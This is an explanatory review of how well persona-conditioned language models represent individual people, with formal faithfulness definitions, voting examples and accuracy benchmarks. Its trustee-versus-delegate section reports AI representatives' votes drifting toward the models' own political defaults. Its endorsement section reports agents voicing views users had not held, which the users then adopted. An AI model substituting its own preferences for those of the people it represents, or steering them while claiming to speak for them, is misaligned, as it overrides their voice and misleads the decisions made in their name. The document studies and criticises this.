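# Faithfulness of persona-conditioned language models to the people they represent

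## Language models that act for particular people

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be given information about one person and asked to answer questions, vote or argue as that person would. The model is faithful to the extent that it does what the person would have done.

On Habermolt, a public website, AI agents take part in discussions on behalf of their users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Suppose a parent signs up. An agent first interviews her in a chat and keeps notes on her views in a text file. Some weeks later, other users open a discussion on whether to ban social media for children under 15. Her agent finds it while checking open discussions on a schedule she set, judges that its notes are good enough to speak for her on this topic, and writes a short opinion on her behalf without asking her first.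 It then ranks the statements that other agents have proposed as common ground, and may add one of its own. A voting rule combines the rankings and picks a winner. She can later edit or withdraw what her agent wrote.

Mistakes can enter well before the vote. Low and Duys (2026), in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, point out that an interview focused on children's mental health will tend to elicit support for the ban from a parent, while one about the state's power over teenagers will tend to elicit opposition from the same parent. They offer this as an illustration, without measurements. Still, the agent can err both in what it records about the parent and in how it later interprets those notes.

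### Policies, personas and training

A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability for each possible response in each situation. A policy can describe a person. Asked about the ban, for example, the parent might say yes with probability 0.7 and no with probability 0.3. A language model is also a policy, because it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *Conditioning* a model means supplying the text that it continues. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives an example: after "Can you come", a model assigns a high probability to "home" and a low one to "bananas", and changing "come" to "eat" reverses this.

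A *persona* is the information about a person that a model receives. It may be thin (age, sex, education, region) or thick (hundreds of survey answers, an interview transcript, years of messages). *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) uses this difference to distinguish the two common practices. Some researchers give a model background traits and ask how a person with those traits would respond. Others give it an archive on one individual and ask how she would respond, which makes the model her "digital twin". Both practices produce a *persona-conditioned policy*, a model whose responses depend on the persona. When such a policy takes a real person's place in a survey, vote or deliberation, it is her *AI representative*, and she is the *represented person*.

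The probabilities come from the model's *weights*, billions of numbers set during training. Models learn from examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026) rather than from rules written by hand. Three terms for kinds of training recur below.

- *Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and learned from more than 45 terabytes of text. A lot of that text is people giving their opinions, so the model also picks up which sorts of people tend to say what.
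- *Post-training* is what the developer does next to turn a text predictor into a usable assistant, for instance by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer.
- *Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower set of examples, which changes the weights again. Developers use it within post-training. In work on AI representatives the word usually means something later: taking a finished model and training it on what real people said, so that it speaks for people better.

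Information about the parent can therefore enter the system in three places. The simplest is the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. A developer can paste in her whole interview, or have software search her records and insert only the passages relevant to the question. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used the search method in *Who are you?* to imitate one of themselves from ten years of chat messages. The second place is a *learned user code*, a short list of numbers that the developer fits to her past answers and feeds to the model alongside the text. A code can capture patterns that nobody has put into words, but because it consists of numbers, she can't read and correct it as she could text in the prompt.

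The third place is the model's weights. Fine-tuning on the parent's own writing puts information about her there. Fine-tuning on data from thousands of other people can teach the model how to use a persona, but all its information about her still comes from the prompt. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, and tested their fine-tuned models only on participants who had played no part in the training.

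### Populations, users and individuals

People use the same models, and often nearly the same prompts, for three jobs with different standards of success.

One job is simulating a population. Argyle and colleagues set out what this takes. Write *V* for a vote and *B* for a backstory, a short description of a voter's background. The model supplies P(*V* | *B*), the probability of each vote given the backstory, and a representative survey supplies P(*B*), how common each backstory is. The predicted result is then

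P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) P(*B*), summed over all backstories.

Two voters with the same backstory get the same probabilities here. This doesn't matter for predicting an election, because the formula requires only the right mix of votes within each backstory. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests a simulator that uses no interviews or training records on individuals, so its predictions aren't about any particular person. The paper measures how close the predicted distribution of answers is to the real one. On held-out questions from survey series included in the simulator's training, the gap was about 0.045, which means that moving 4.5% of the answers from one option to another would make the two distributions match. The gap for a statistical model using demographics was about 0.051.

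Serving a user's tastes is different from representing her. An assistant that remembers the parent is vegetarian and hates early flights succeeds if she is pleased with what it books, and she may be most pleased with something she would never have found. Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish personalised agents, which are tools customised for a user, from personal agents, which replicate the user. The difference is clear in a vote. An agent that votes for whatever would serve the parent's family best may be doing her a favour, but it isn't representing her if she would have voted the other way.

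To represent a named individual, a model must contribute what she would have contributed, and sounding like her is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Wellyanto and colleagues devised a game in which a judge chats with a real person and an imitator about questions such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, then guesses which is which. Judges preferred the researchers' system to the target's own friends in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. Even a decisive win would be little evidence that the system could vote as the target would on a social media ban.

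A model can match the opinions of a population without matching those of the individuals in it. Suppose that 60 of 100 parents favour a ban and 40 oppose it, and that a model's answers for each parent also split 60 to 40. The model has reproduced the group's split exactly. But if it assigned those answers at random, it would be right about only 52 parents on average (36 supporters and 16 opponents). At worst it would be right about 20, by answering yes for all 40 opponents and only 20 of the supporters. A rule that answers yes for everybody would be right about 60 parents, but it would put the group's split at 100 to 0.

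A model that is right about most parents can still get the total wrong. If 60 of 100 parents are supporters and the model mistakes ten of them for opponents, it is right about 90 parents but produces a tie.

A similar gap appears in real data. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey. They compared each synthetic respondent's answers to 15 attitude questions with the participant's own answers and with an estimate of the typical answer for that profile. The answers of the two models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer.

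Both are small models from 2025, and stronger ones might do better, but the profile limits how well any model can do. It accounted for only about 19% of the variation in the real people's answers, so even a rule that always gave the typical answer for the profile would correlate only about 0.44 (the square root of 0.19) with the individuals' answers. Some of the remaining variation is noise, since people answer carelessly or change their minds. The rest comes from differences between people with the same profile, such as two 40-year-old teachers from Lyon, and a better model can't recover those differences from the profile.

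Giving a model more text about a person doesn't automatically make its answers more faithful to that person. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models a user's social media posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that user. They then ran the models again without the posts and found that the posts had not consistently improved the predictions. The models did best for people near the middle of each trait, where a generic answer is also nearly right, so a low average error could hide how little a model had learned about any particular person. The study used older models, including GPT-4, but rerunning the test without the persona is a useful check on any model.

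### What people use them for

Survey research is the most established use. Researchers want answers to questions they never asked, or from people they can't afford to reach, and a model supplies them in minutes. How much an error matters depends on how the answers are used. Mistakes about individuals do no harm if an analyst wants only the overall share in favour and the mistakes cancel out, but they ruin the analysis if a company or ministry wants to know which people within a group think differently from the rest. Suchecki and Florès make a similar distinction, accepting synthetic respondents for pretesting questionnaires and comparing broad segments, but rejecting them as twins of individual people or for studying differences within a segment.

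A second use is testing a *decision mechanism* before adopting it for real people. A decision mechanism is the procedure that turns participants' contributions into a group outcome, such as majority vote, averaging, or an AI mediator that reads everyone's opinions and drafts a consensus statement. Jarrett and colleagues envisioned that a designer with good representatives could try many versions of a mediator on simulated groups and keep the best. Bad representatives would lead the designer to the wrong version. This could plausibly happen if the representatives are all closer to the typical opinion than the people are, because almost any mediator would then look good at producing agreement. The designer can still correct the mistake if someone then tests the chosen mechanism on real participants. Jarrett and colleagues insist on such a check, and say that they do not advocate using representatives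 as substitutes for human accountability in decisions.

Habermolt goes further and lets representatives deliberate for people who are absent. A representative's error can directly affect the decision, with no later trial to catch it. Low and colleagues warn that agents that misrepresent their users could distort outcomes while giving the appearance of broad participation, and that the people affected might never notice. The argument for accepting this risk is that absent people would often have no voice otherwise. Low and Duys give the example of a tenant committee that settles a rent increase without most of the tenants, and argue that agents should take part in deliberations where convening more people costs too much. They also grant that predicting what someone would prefer is very different from having a mandate to act for her. This seems right, since even an agent that always voted exactly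 as the parent would have voted would still need her permission.

### Where the idea came from

Low and Duys trace proposals to predict citizens' views by algorithm back to at least 2018, under the name "augmented democracy". Language models made the idea practical. Argyle and colleagues wrote backstories for thousands of real participants in American surveys, conditioned GPT-3 on each one, and called the results "silicon samples". In one study, they took lists of four words that people in an existing survey had used to describe supporters of each US party, had GPT-3 produce similar lists, and hired people to guess whether a human or GPT-3 had written each one. The raters judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human. Argyle and colleagues studied groups throughout, and they state explicitly that this kind of accuracy does not imply that the model can simulate a specific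 individual. That caveat is easy to overlook because each silicon subject is based on a real person's details.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how well models could simulate specific individuals. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the researchers put each transcript into a model's prompt and compared its answers with that person's. In the current version of the study, prompts with only demographics did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, and prompts with interviews did clearly better. The current title is more modest than an earlier one, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, and the change was probably wise. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found five distortions in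 people's digital twins and listed "insufficient individuation" first. It invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes.

In 2023 Jarrett and colleagues presented a paper at a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that treated representing individuals as a problem of its own. Their representative takes part in a group process, so it has to be judged partly by the decision the group reaches, and not only by how well it matches a person's questionnaire answers. This raises three questions. The first is what it means to represent a parent faithfully, when she might answer differently next week and some differences between her words and the model's wouldn't affect the decision. The second is whether training can make a model faithful to her, or whether it will keep drifting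 back towards parents in general. The third is whether the decision changes when a whole group sends somewhat unfaithful representatives, and if so, in whose favour.

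## What it means for a representative to be faithful

The parent's agent might write her opinion in better English than she would have used, and that difference perhaps doesn't matter. But if it leaves out the one condition on which her support for the ban depended, it has misrepresented her, even if the rest sounds like her. To tell these cases apart, Jarrett and colleagues propose that a difference between a person and her representative matters if it changes what the participants can expect to get from the group's decision.

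### The formal setting

Economists who study group decisions often start from a *social choice function*, a rule that goes straight from everybody's preferences to an outcome. In practice nobody can observe preferences directly, so a group needs a decision mechanism that works on what people say and do. Jarrett and colleagues describe the process with these pieces:

- *n* people take part, and the letter *i* stands for any one of them.
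- θᵢ is person *i*'s *type*, meaning her preferences over the possible outcomes.
- *x* is a *state*, which contains everything that has happened so far, such as the question, earlier contributions and the current draft.
- *u* is the set of contributions that the participants make in a state, for instance their votes, opinions or criticisms.
- πᵢ is person *i*'s *behaviour*, the probability that she makes each possible contribution in each state. It is a policy in the sense of the previous section. Without the subscript, π is the behaviour of everyone together.
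- τ is the decision mechanism. Given a state and a set of contributions, it fixes the probability of each possible next state. A vote count leaves nothing to chance, but a language model may write different drafts from the same opinions.
- ω is the *outcome*, the state in which the process stops after a set number of steps, *T*.
- *g*ᵢ(ω, θᵢ) is person *i*'s *payoff*, a number for how good outcome ω is for someone with her preferences.

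In their example, three to five people discuss a question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. The question is the opening state. Each person writes an opinion, and an AI mediator turns the opinions into a draft consensus statement, which becomes the next state. Each person then criticises the draft, and the mediator writes a revised statement, which is the outcome. A person's payoff is how much she agrees with the revised statement.

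A behaviour includes responses to states that never occur. The parent's πᵢ includes what she would have written about a draft that the mediator didn't produce, so a record of what she actually wrote shows only part of it. Behaviour can also conflict with type, as when she wants the ban but misreads the ballot and votes against it. Jarrett and colleagues compare representatives with people's behaviour, so a representative that meets their definition may have to repeat her mistake.

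### From exact copies to equivalent outcomes

Let π′ be the group's behaviour when representatives replace some or all of the participants. Jarrett and colleagues give three conditions under which π′ could count as equivalent to π.

The most demanding form of faithfulness is *cloning*, which requires every possible set of contributions to have the same probability under π′ as under π in every state. A clone of the parent would make her spelling mistakes as often as she does.

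*One-step equivalence* compares the effects of behaviour over a single step. Take any function *Q* that gives a score to a state together with the contributions made in it. If the group is in state *x* and contributes *u*, the average score one step later is

Σ τ(*y* | *x*, *u*) Σ π(*v* | *y*) *Q*(*y*, *v*),

where the outer sum runs over the possible next states *y* and the inner sum over the possible contributions *v* in each. In words, the mechanism moves the group to a new state, the participants respond to it, and the formula averages the score over everything that could happen. One-step equivalence requires this average to be the same with π′ in place of π, for every starting point, every mechanism in some chosen class and every scoring function in some chosen class.

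*Outcome equivalence* compares only the payoff that each participant can expect from the whole episode. We compute this by starting with the payoffs at the end and using the formula above to average them back, one step at a time, to the beginning. The representatives are outcome-equivalent to the people if these expected payoffs are the same, again for every mechanism and payoff function in the chosen classes.

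Proposition 1 of the paper is that the conditions are nested:

clones ⊆ one-step equivalents ⊆ outcome equivalents.

Every clone satisfies one-step equivalence, because identical behaviour has identical effects. Every one-step equivalent satisfies outcome equivalence, because two groups that have the same effect at each step also have the same effect after *T* steps. This second implication requires the class of scoring functions to be closed, meaning that averaging a function in the class gives another function in the class. Jarrett and colleagues also show that if the classes contain every possible mechanism and every possible scoring function, every one-step equivalent is also a clone. Some mechanism then leads to any given state, and some scoring function picks out any given response there, so any difference in behaviour would be detected.

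Outcome equivalence can be strictly looser than the other two. Suppose a representative gives the same criticisms as the parent but always begins with "Thank you for the draft", while she would vary her opening. If the mediator ignores pleasantries, everyone's expected payoff is unchanged, so the representative is outcome-equivalent to her. But it is not a clone, and it is not one-step equivalent either, because a function that awards a point for any other opening would always give the representative zero and sometimes give the parent one. The proof assumes that the final payoff depends only on the outcome. If participants also cared how the last message was worded, the fixed greeting could change their payoffs and the argument would fail.

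This is why Jarrett and colleagues call cloning "too strong" as a test. They imagine splitting each contribution into a part that is relevant to the mechanism and a part that isn't, roughly content and style. One could then require a match on content only. But usually nobody can say in advance which parts are content. A polite opening, for example, is irrelevant to a vote count but might well affect a mediator that weighs how strongly people feel.

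They also call cloning "too weak", which makes sense for the approximate clones that people can actually build, though not for an exact clone, which by their own proposition passes every other test. A representative that responds as the parent would 95% of the time looks good when someone checks its responses one by one. But if the errors are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of getting through a ten-exchange discussion without one (0.95¹⁰). An early error may also produce a draft that she would never have faced, and lead the discussion into situations her records don't cover. An average over single responses doesn't show these effects, or whether the errors fall on small talk or on the final vote.

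To grade imperfect representatives, Jarrett and colleagues define

Representativity(π, π′) = max *L*( E[*Q*(ω)] under π, E[*Q*(ω)] under π′ ).

Here E[*Q*(ω)] is the list of each participant's expected payoff, *L* is a measure of the distance between two such lists, and the maximum runs over all mechanisms and payoff functions in the chosen classes. Despite its name, the quantity measures a discrepancy, so lower is better and zero is perfect. The maximum makes it a worst-case measure, so if a group of representatives does well under nine mechanisms and badly under a tenth, the tenth determines its score.

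Equal expected payoffs don't guarantee equal outcomes. A compromise worth 5 to everyone has the same expected payoff as a coin toss between outcomes worth 10 and 0, but few people would consider them the same decision. A wider class of payoff functions solves this. If the class includes, for each possible outcome, a function that equals 1 when that outcome occurs and 0 otherwise, a discrepancy of zero means that every outcome is as likely with the representatives as with the people.

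### One wrong vote under two rules

Suppose three parents, Ana, Ben and Carla, vote on how their school association should spend £9,000. The options are lockers for pupils' phones during lessons and extra hours for the school counsellor. Ana and Ben want the lockers, and Carla wants the counsellor. The association might give all the money to the majority's choice or split it in proportion to the votes.

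| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Majority rule | Proportional split (lockers / counsellor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents vote | lockers | lockers | counsellor | lockers | £6,000 / £3,000 |
| Carla's representative errs | lockers | lockers | lockers | lockers | £9,000 / £0 |
| Ben's representative errs | lockers | counsellor | counsellor | counsellor | £3,000 / £6,000 |
| Ben's and Carla's representatives trade places | lockers | counsellor | lockers | lockers | £6,000 / £3,000 |

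When Carla's representative votes for the lockers by mistake, the lockers still win under majority rule, so the error changes no one's payoff. Under the proportional split, the counsellor loses £3,000. Let each parent's payoff be the share of the money that goes to the option they prefer, and let *L* be the average absolute difference in payoffs. Under the split, the parents' own votes give Ana and Ben two thirds each and Carla one third. With the error, Ana and Ben get 1 and Carla gets 0. Each payoff has moved by a third, so the discrepancy is 1/3 under the split and 0 under majority rule. If the class contains both rules, representativity is the larger value, 1/3.

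An error by Ben's representative does more damage under majority rule, because his vote decided the outcome. All the money moves to the other option, and every payoff and the score change by 1. Each representative cast one vote and got it wrong, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would rate them equally bad.

Outcome equivalence therefore depends on the voting rule and how everybody else votes, as well as on the representative. This is useful when choosing a rule, since some rules tolerate errors that others don't. A claim that an agent is "faithful" in this sense is also incomplete unless it states the rules for which it holds.

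### When two representatives trade places

The last row of the table is a harder case for the definition. Suppose Ben's representative always acts as Carla would, and Carla's always acts as Ben would. There are still two votes for the lockers and one for the counsellor, so majority rule gives the same winner and the proportional split gives the same amounts. The result is also unchanged under every other *anonymous* rule, meaning one whose result depends on which contributions came in and not on who made them. If the class of rules contains only anonymous ones, the discrepancy is exactly zero, even though Ben's and Carla's representatives have each voted against what the person they represent wants.

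For some purposes, swapping the representatives makes no difference. A designer who only wants to compare anonymous mediators in simulation would draw the same conclusions from the swapped group as from the correct one. It is much harder to say that nobody has lost anything when the representatives actually act for Ben and Carla. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* starts from the definition that to represent is to "make present again". Carla's view is present in this vote only because Ben's agent happened to express it. If Ben had sent no agent, her view would not have been counted.

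The swap becomes detectable when the class also includes rules that are not anonymous. Suppose the association gives each parent one vote per child, and Carla has three children while Ana and Ben have one each. When the parents vote, the counsellor wins by 3 to 2. With the representatives swapped, the lockers win by 4 to 1. One such rule is enough to make the worst-case discrepancy positive. A systematic way to add such rules is to include, for each person, the rule under which that person alone decides. If the payoff functions distinguish all the outcomes, the discrepancy under these rules is zero only if every representative votes each way with the same probability as the person it represents.

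But if the class is widened, a representative could fail the test because of rules that nobody intends to use. The association may never weight votes by children, for example, and would probably never let Carla decide alone. Outcome equivalence was attractive because it tolerated harmless differences, and each added rule reduces that tolerance. In the extreme case, if the class includes a mechanism whose outcome is a word-for-word transcript with names attached, and the payoffs can depend on any detail of it, then every habit of speech counts again and the definition once more requires a clone.

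The evidence also gets harder to collect when a mediator writes drafts and asks for criticisms. Anyone with a record of the votes can recount them under a new rule, but each new mediator writes new drafts, and somebody has to find out how Carla would have responded to them. The only sure way is to ask her, which takes the time her representative was meant to save.

Replacing people one at a time is an easier check, and it catches this swap without any unusual rules. If Ana and Carla vote for themselves and only Ben sends his representative, the counsellor wins under majority rule, which reveals the error. Jarrett and colleagues used both kinds of replacement in their experiment, though with a single mediator rather than a wide class of mechanisms. One-at-a-time replacement isn't enough on its own either. Representatives that run on the same model might each vote the right way with the right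 probability but tend to err in the same episodes, which would show up only when they vote together.

### Which of her views counts

All of this takes the person's behaviour, π, as given. We still have to define what the parent "would have done", which could mean at least three things: the answer she would give today, a more stable preference behind her answers, or the view she would reach after thinking it over.

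The answer a person would give today is the easiest to check, because one can ask her. But people often answer the same question differently a few weeks later, and her answer may partly reflect poor sleep or a careless reading of the question. An agent deserves no credit for predicting a careless answer. Her stable preference, the part of her view that would recur if one asked her repeatedly, is a more sensible target for a vote she won't attend, particularly on a platform like Habermolt, where her agent may act weeks after the interview.

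A person may not have a stable preference, though. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in Britain to build agents that expressed their preferences about household energy. He chose the topic partly because most people have no settled views about it. Few have considered, for example, whether a supplier should be able to slow down electric car charging when there is little wind or sunshine. People make up their minds about such questions while answering them, and the wording of the question or an argument in the agent's reply can affect the view they form. Fell concludes that even a separate survey, completed without seeing the agent's answers, can't provide a stable truth for scoring an agent. This seems right for new and obscure questions, but it is less convincing when someone has already thought about the question at length, as a parent has after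 arguing with her teenagers about phones for three years.

The problem is more acute in deliberation, because people are supposed to change their minds during it. Suppose the parent favours the ban, and an agent working from her interview notes takes her place in the discussion. Another participant describes a child whose only friends are online. This would have changed the parent's mind, but the agent will defend the ban to the end. It faithfully reports what she said in the interview but doesn't do what she would have done.

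Some evidence suggests that people's views change more when they take part in a discussion themselves than when an agent speaks for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities before and after a discussion. When participants spoke for themselves, in a group otherwise made up of AI agents, their preferred budgets moved by 15.4 percentage points on average. When an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them, their budgets moved by 13.9 points. The difference is statistically significant but small. It may be larger for people who are truly absent, because these participants rated each process as it happened and so had some opportunity to hear the arguments. No condition had people simply divide the budget twice, so we can't tell how much of either change came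 from persuasion rather than ordinary inconsistency.

The formal setting covers the parent who would have changed her mind, because a behaviour specifies a response in every state, and the state includes the arguments made so far. A representative that matches her behaviour will support the ban at first and drop that support on hearing about the child. Building one requires information about how she reacts to arguments as well as what she thinks, and an interview about her opinions may contain almost nothing on her reactions. An agent can also err by yielding too easily. One participant in the study by Anthis and colleagues complained that their agent "was steamrolled".

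Her payoff is harder to accommodate because it depends on her type, which the definitions treat as fixed. If the discussion changes what she wants, she would rate the same outcome differently before and after it. One could include both ratings in the class of payoff functions and require equivalence under each. That would detect more errors, but it wouldn't settle which preference the decision ought to serve.

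### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have argued for centuries about a similar choice for human representatives. A *delegate* follows the expressed preferences of the people she represents, while a *trustee* follows her own judgement about what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the delegate view with James Madison, a framer of the US constitution, and the trustee view with Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

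Most tests of AI representatives assume that they should be delegates, since the tests score a model by how often it predicts what the person said. The case for a trustee is that people sometimes vote against their own interests because they lack time or information. A well-informed agent that knowingly copied such a vote might serve them badly. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should follow our "extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want if we knew more and had thought longer. In the parent's case, a trustee would follow the view the parent would hold under those conditions.

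Burke's view of representation fits poorly with fidelity to individuals. He held that a member of Parliament should serve the interest of the whole nation rather than that of Bristol. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, notes that Burke saw the interest a representative serves as objective and impersonal, not attached to particular people. Such a representative could do an excellent job without knowing anything about the parent. An AI trustee for her would have the narrower task of working out what is good for her in particular, and whether a language model can do that is a separate question.

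Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had four language models vote in both ways on behalf of 100 invented American voters. For the delegate votes, the model predicted how the voter would vote. For one version of the trustee votes, it rated how good a yes and a no would each be for the voter, from 0 to 100, in six successive five-year periods. The researchers then added up each option's ratings as

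*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + … + α⁵*u*₅,

where *u*₀ is the rating for the first five years and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The trustee voted for the option with the higher total. The researchers also asked each model what it thought of each policy without mentioning any voter, and called this its default.

On policies that divide experts, the trustee votes moved towards the models' own defaults. With heavy weight on the long term, the share of votes that matched the model's default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Republicans' votes changed far more than Democrats'. Averaged over the models, the share matching the default rose from 19% to 62% for voters with Republican profiles and fell from 92% to 86% for those with Democratic profiles.

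Fulay and colleagues see a benefit on questions where experts agree. Support for limits on carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because every model's default matched the expert view on all of these questions, so a model that ignored the voter and gave its own opinion would have produced much the same improvement. The voters were also invented, so the researchers could not ask them whether the trustee had served them well. The models are now old, and newer ones may reason better about a person's circumstances, but that alone wouldn't show whether the voter's values or the model's had decided the vote.

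A delegate seems the safer default for someone who will not be there to object, because one can detect its errors by comparing its vote with hers. When a trustee departs from what she would have said, the cause could be good judgement or the model's own politics, and the vote alone won't show which. Pitkin's advice, as the encyclopedia reports it, was to keep both ideals despite the tension between them. A representative may go against her constituents' wishes, and they should then judge her by the reasons she gives. An AI representative could easily record a reason whenever it departs from the parent's stated view. But language models are good at producing plausible reasons for almost anything, so whether this is a real safeguard depends on how well the parent can judge those reasons.

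### The person's own endorsement

Perhaps an agent is faithful if the person it represents endorses what it did in their name after seeing it. Jarrett and colleagues lean toward this view. They write that any notion of a representative is most solidly grounded in human endorsement, and they treat the model that estimated payoffs in their experiment as a stand-in for that endorsement.

There are good reasons to let the person represented judge whether an agent is faithful to her. She knows things about her views that no record contains. She can also say which differences matter, which the formal account couldn't do without a list of mechanisms and payoffs. If the agent left out her worry about enforcement, she can say whether that worry was minor or central to her view. She can choose between a delegate and a trustee, perhaps asking for a trustee on pension funds and a delegate on anything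 to do with her children. And where an agent acts in her name, she has a claim to be able to overrule it even if she is a poor judge of its accuracy.

The parent's endorsement is different from acceptance by others. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld has proposed that someone counts as a representative when the relevant audience accepts them as one. This allows for undemocratic cases, as noted in the encyclopedia. On this view, an agent could become the parent's representative because a platform treats it as hers, even if she has never seen what it wrote.

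People may endorse things they would never have said. In Fell's study, GPT-5 wrote a description of each participant from a background survey. The participant corrected it in an interview of about an hour, answered three test scenarios, compared the agent's answers with their own, and helped to revise the description where the answers differed. In a later survey, participants and agents responded separately to new scenarios, and the participants then rated their agents without seeing how the answers compared. Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Yet the direction of the agent's answers matched the person's in every case for some people and in hardly any for others. Some participants chose "neither" when asked whether they supported or opposed a proposal, but no agent did. When a person and their agent disagreed about the direction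 of their answer on the plan to slow down car charging, the person always opposed the plan and the agent supported it.

For example, one participant wanted cheaper energy for poor households to be available only at certain times of day, partly because this might discourage people from sitting in front of the television. The agent's answer focused on how hard it can be for such households to shift their energy use. After reading it, the participant said that the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The agent had expressed a kinder view than the one the participant had given, and the participant adopted it.

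Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes. The interview ended once the agent's answers looked right, so most people had only seen the agent succeed. People readily accept vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. They also like things they helped to make and prefer to see themselves as considerate. One mostly qualitative study of twelve people can't show how common any of this is. The agents also tended to give similar answers to one another, which no participant could have noticed because each saw only their own agent's answers.

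Not every such change of mind is a failure of representation. Another participant had objected to automatic control of household appliances. After reading the agent's answer, he realised that he objected only to control by an outside company and would be happy to use smart controls himself. He seems to have found a better way to express a view he already held. An observer would find this case hard to distinguish from that of the television, because in both an agent said something new and a person agreed.

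Endorsement is therefore more informative if the person records her own answer before seeing the agent's. She can then be asked about the points where the two differ. If she says that a difference is trivial, it probably is. If she says that she now prefers the agent's answer, that is a reason to update the agent's information about her, but it shouldn't count as a successful prediction. Low and colleagues found the same ambiguity on Habermolt, where an edit to an agent's opinion doesn't show whether the agent had misrepresented its user or the user had since changed her mind. They suggest asking users which it was when they make the correction.

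A person can also endorse what an agent said without being content to have it speak for them. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions accurately and had not said things they wouldn't say, but they were more satisfied when they spoke for themselves. Their ratings of the agent's accuracy explained almost none of that difference. One participant felt they had "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview".

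## Measuring faithfulness to one person

People may endorse answers they would never have given, so most researchers test a model against answers the person gave without seeing the model's. They ask her some questions, keep her answers out of the prompt, have the model answer the same questions in her place, and compare the two sets of answers. The conclusion depends a lot on how they score the comparison, and two teams reached opposite conclusions about the same digital twins largely because they used different scores.

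### The usual scores

The simplest score is the share of questions on which the model picks the same option as the person. For questions with a numerical scale, researchers usually use the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the model's answers and the person's. They can convert this error to an accuracy by dividing it by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. If the person answers 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the model answers 4, the error is 2 and the range is 4, so the accuracy is 50%.

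People don't always answer the same question the same way twice. Researchers therefore often ask them the same questions again a few weeks later, and divide the model's accuracy by how accurately people reproduce their own first answers. A ratio of 100% means that the model predicts a person's first answers as well as that person's second answers do.

Park and colleagues applied this to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey of attitudes and background. When participants answered the questions again two weeks later, 79.5% of their answers matched their original ones. The current version of the study runs the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5, with the following results.

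| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by retest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

The 85% ratio that other papers often quote for interviews comes from the first version of the study. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

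*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a public dataset for tests of this kind. In four survey waves, which took almost two and a half hours in total, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The fourth wave repeated 88 of the questions, and the digital twins had to predict a person's answers to these 88 from that person's other answers. The twins scored 71.7%, about 88% of the 81.7% that people scored against their own earlier answers. The twins' score stayed between 67.9% and 71.9% when the prompt, format or model changed.

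Answering the same questions at random scored 59.2%, which is 72% of the retest figure, so a ratio of 88% is further from success than it sounds.

### How accurate a predictor can be without knowing anyone

Suppose a question has answers from 0 to 100, the average human answer (the *item mean*) is 50, and people's answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. A rule that predicts 50 for everybody uses no information about any individual. The average distance from the mean in a normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation, so the rule is off by about 16 points on average, which would be reported as 84% accuracy.

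If people's answers on two occasions correlate 0.6, the difference between a person's two answers has a standard deviation of 20 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)), or about 18. Her earlier answer then differs from her later one by about 14 points on average. A predictor that always gave the stable part of each person's answer would still be off by 10 points on average, because the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 20 × √(1 − 0.6), or about 13.

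| Prediction | Average error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random number from 0 to 100 | 29 | 71% |
| The item mean | 16 | 84% |
| The person's own answer on another occasion | 14 | 86% |
| The recurring part of the person's answer | 10 | 90% |

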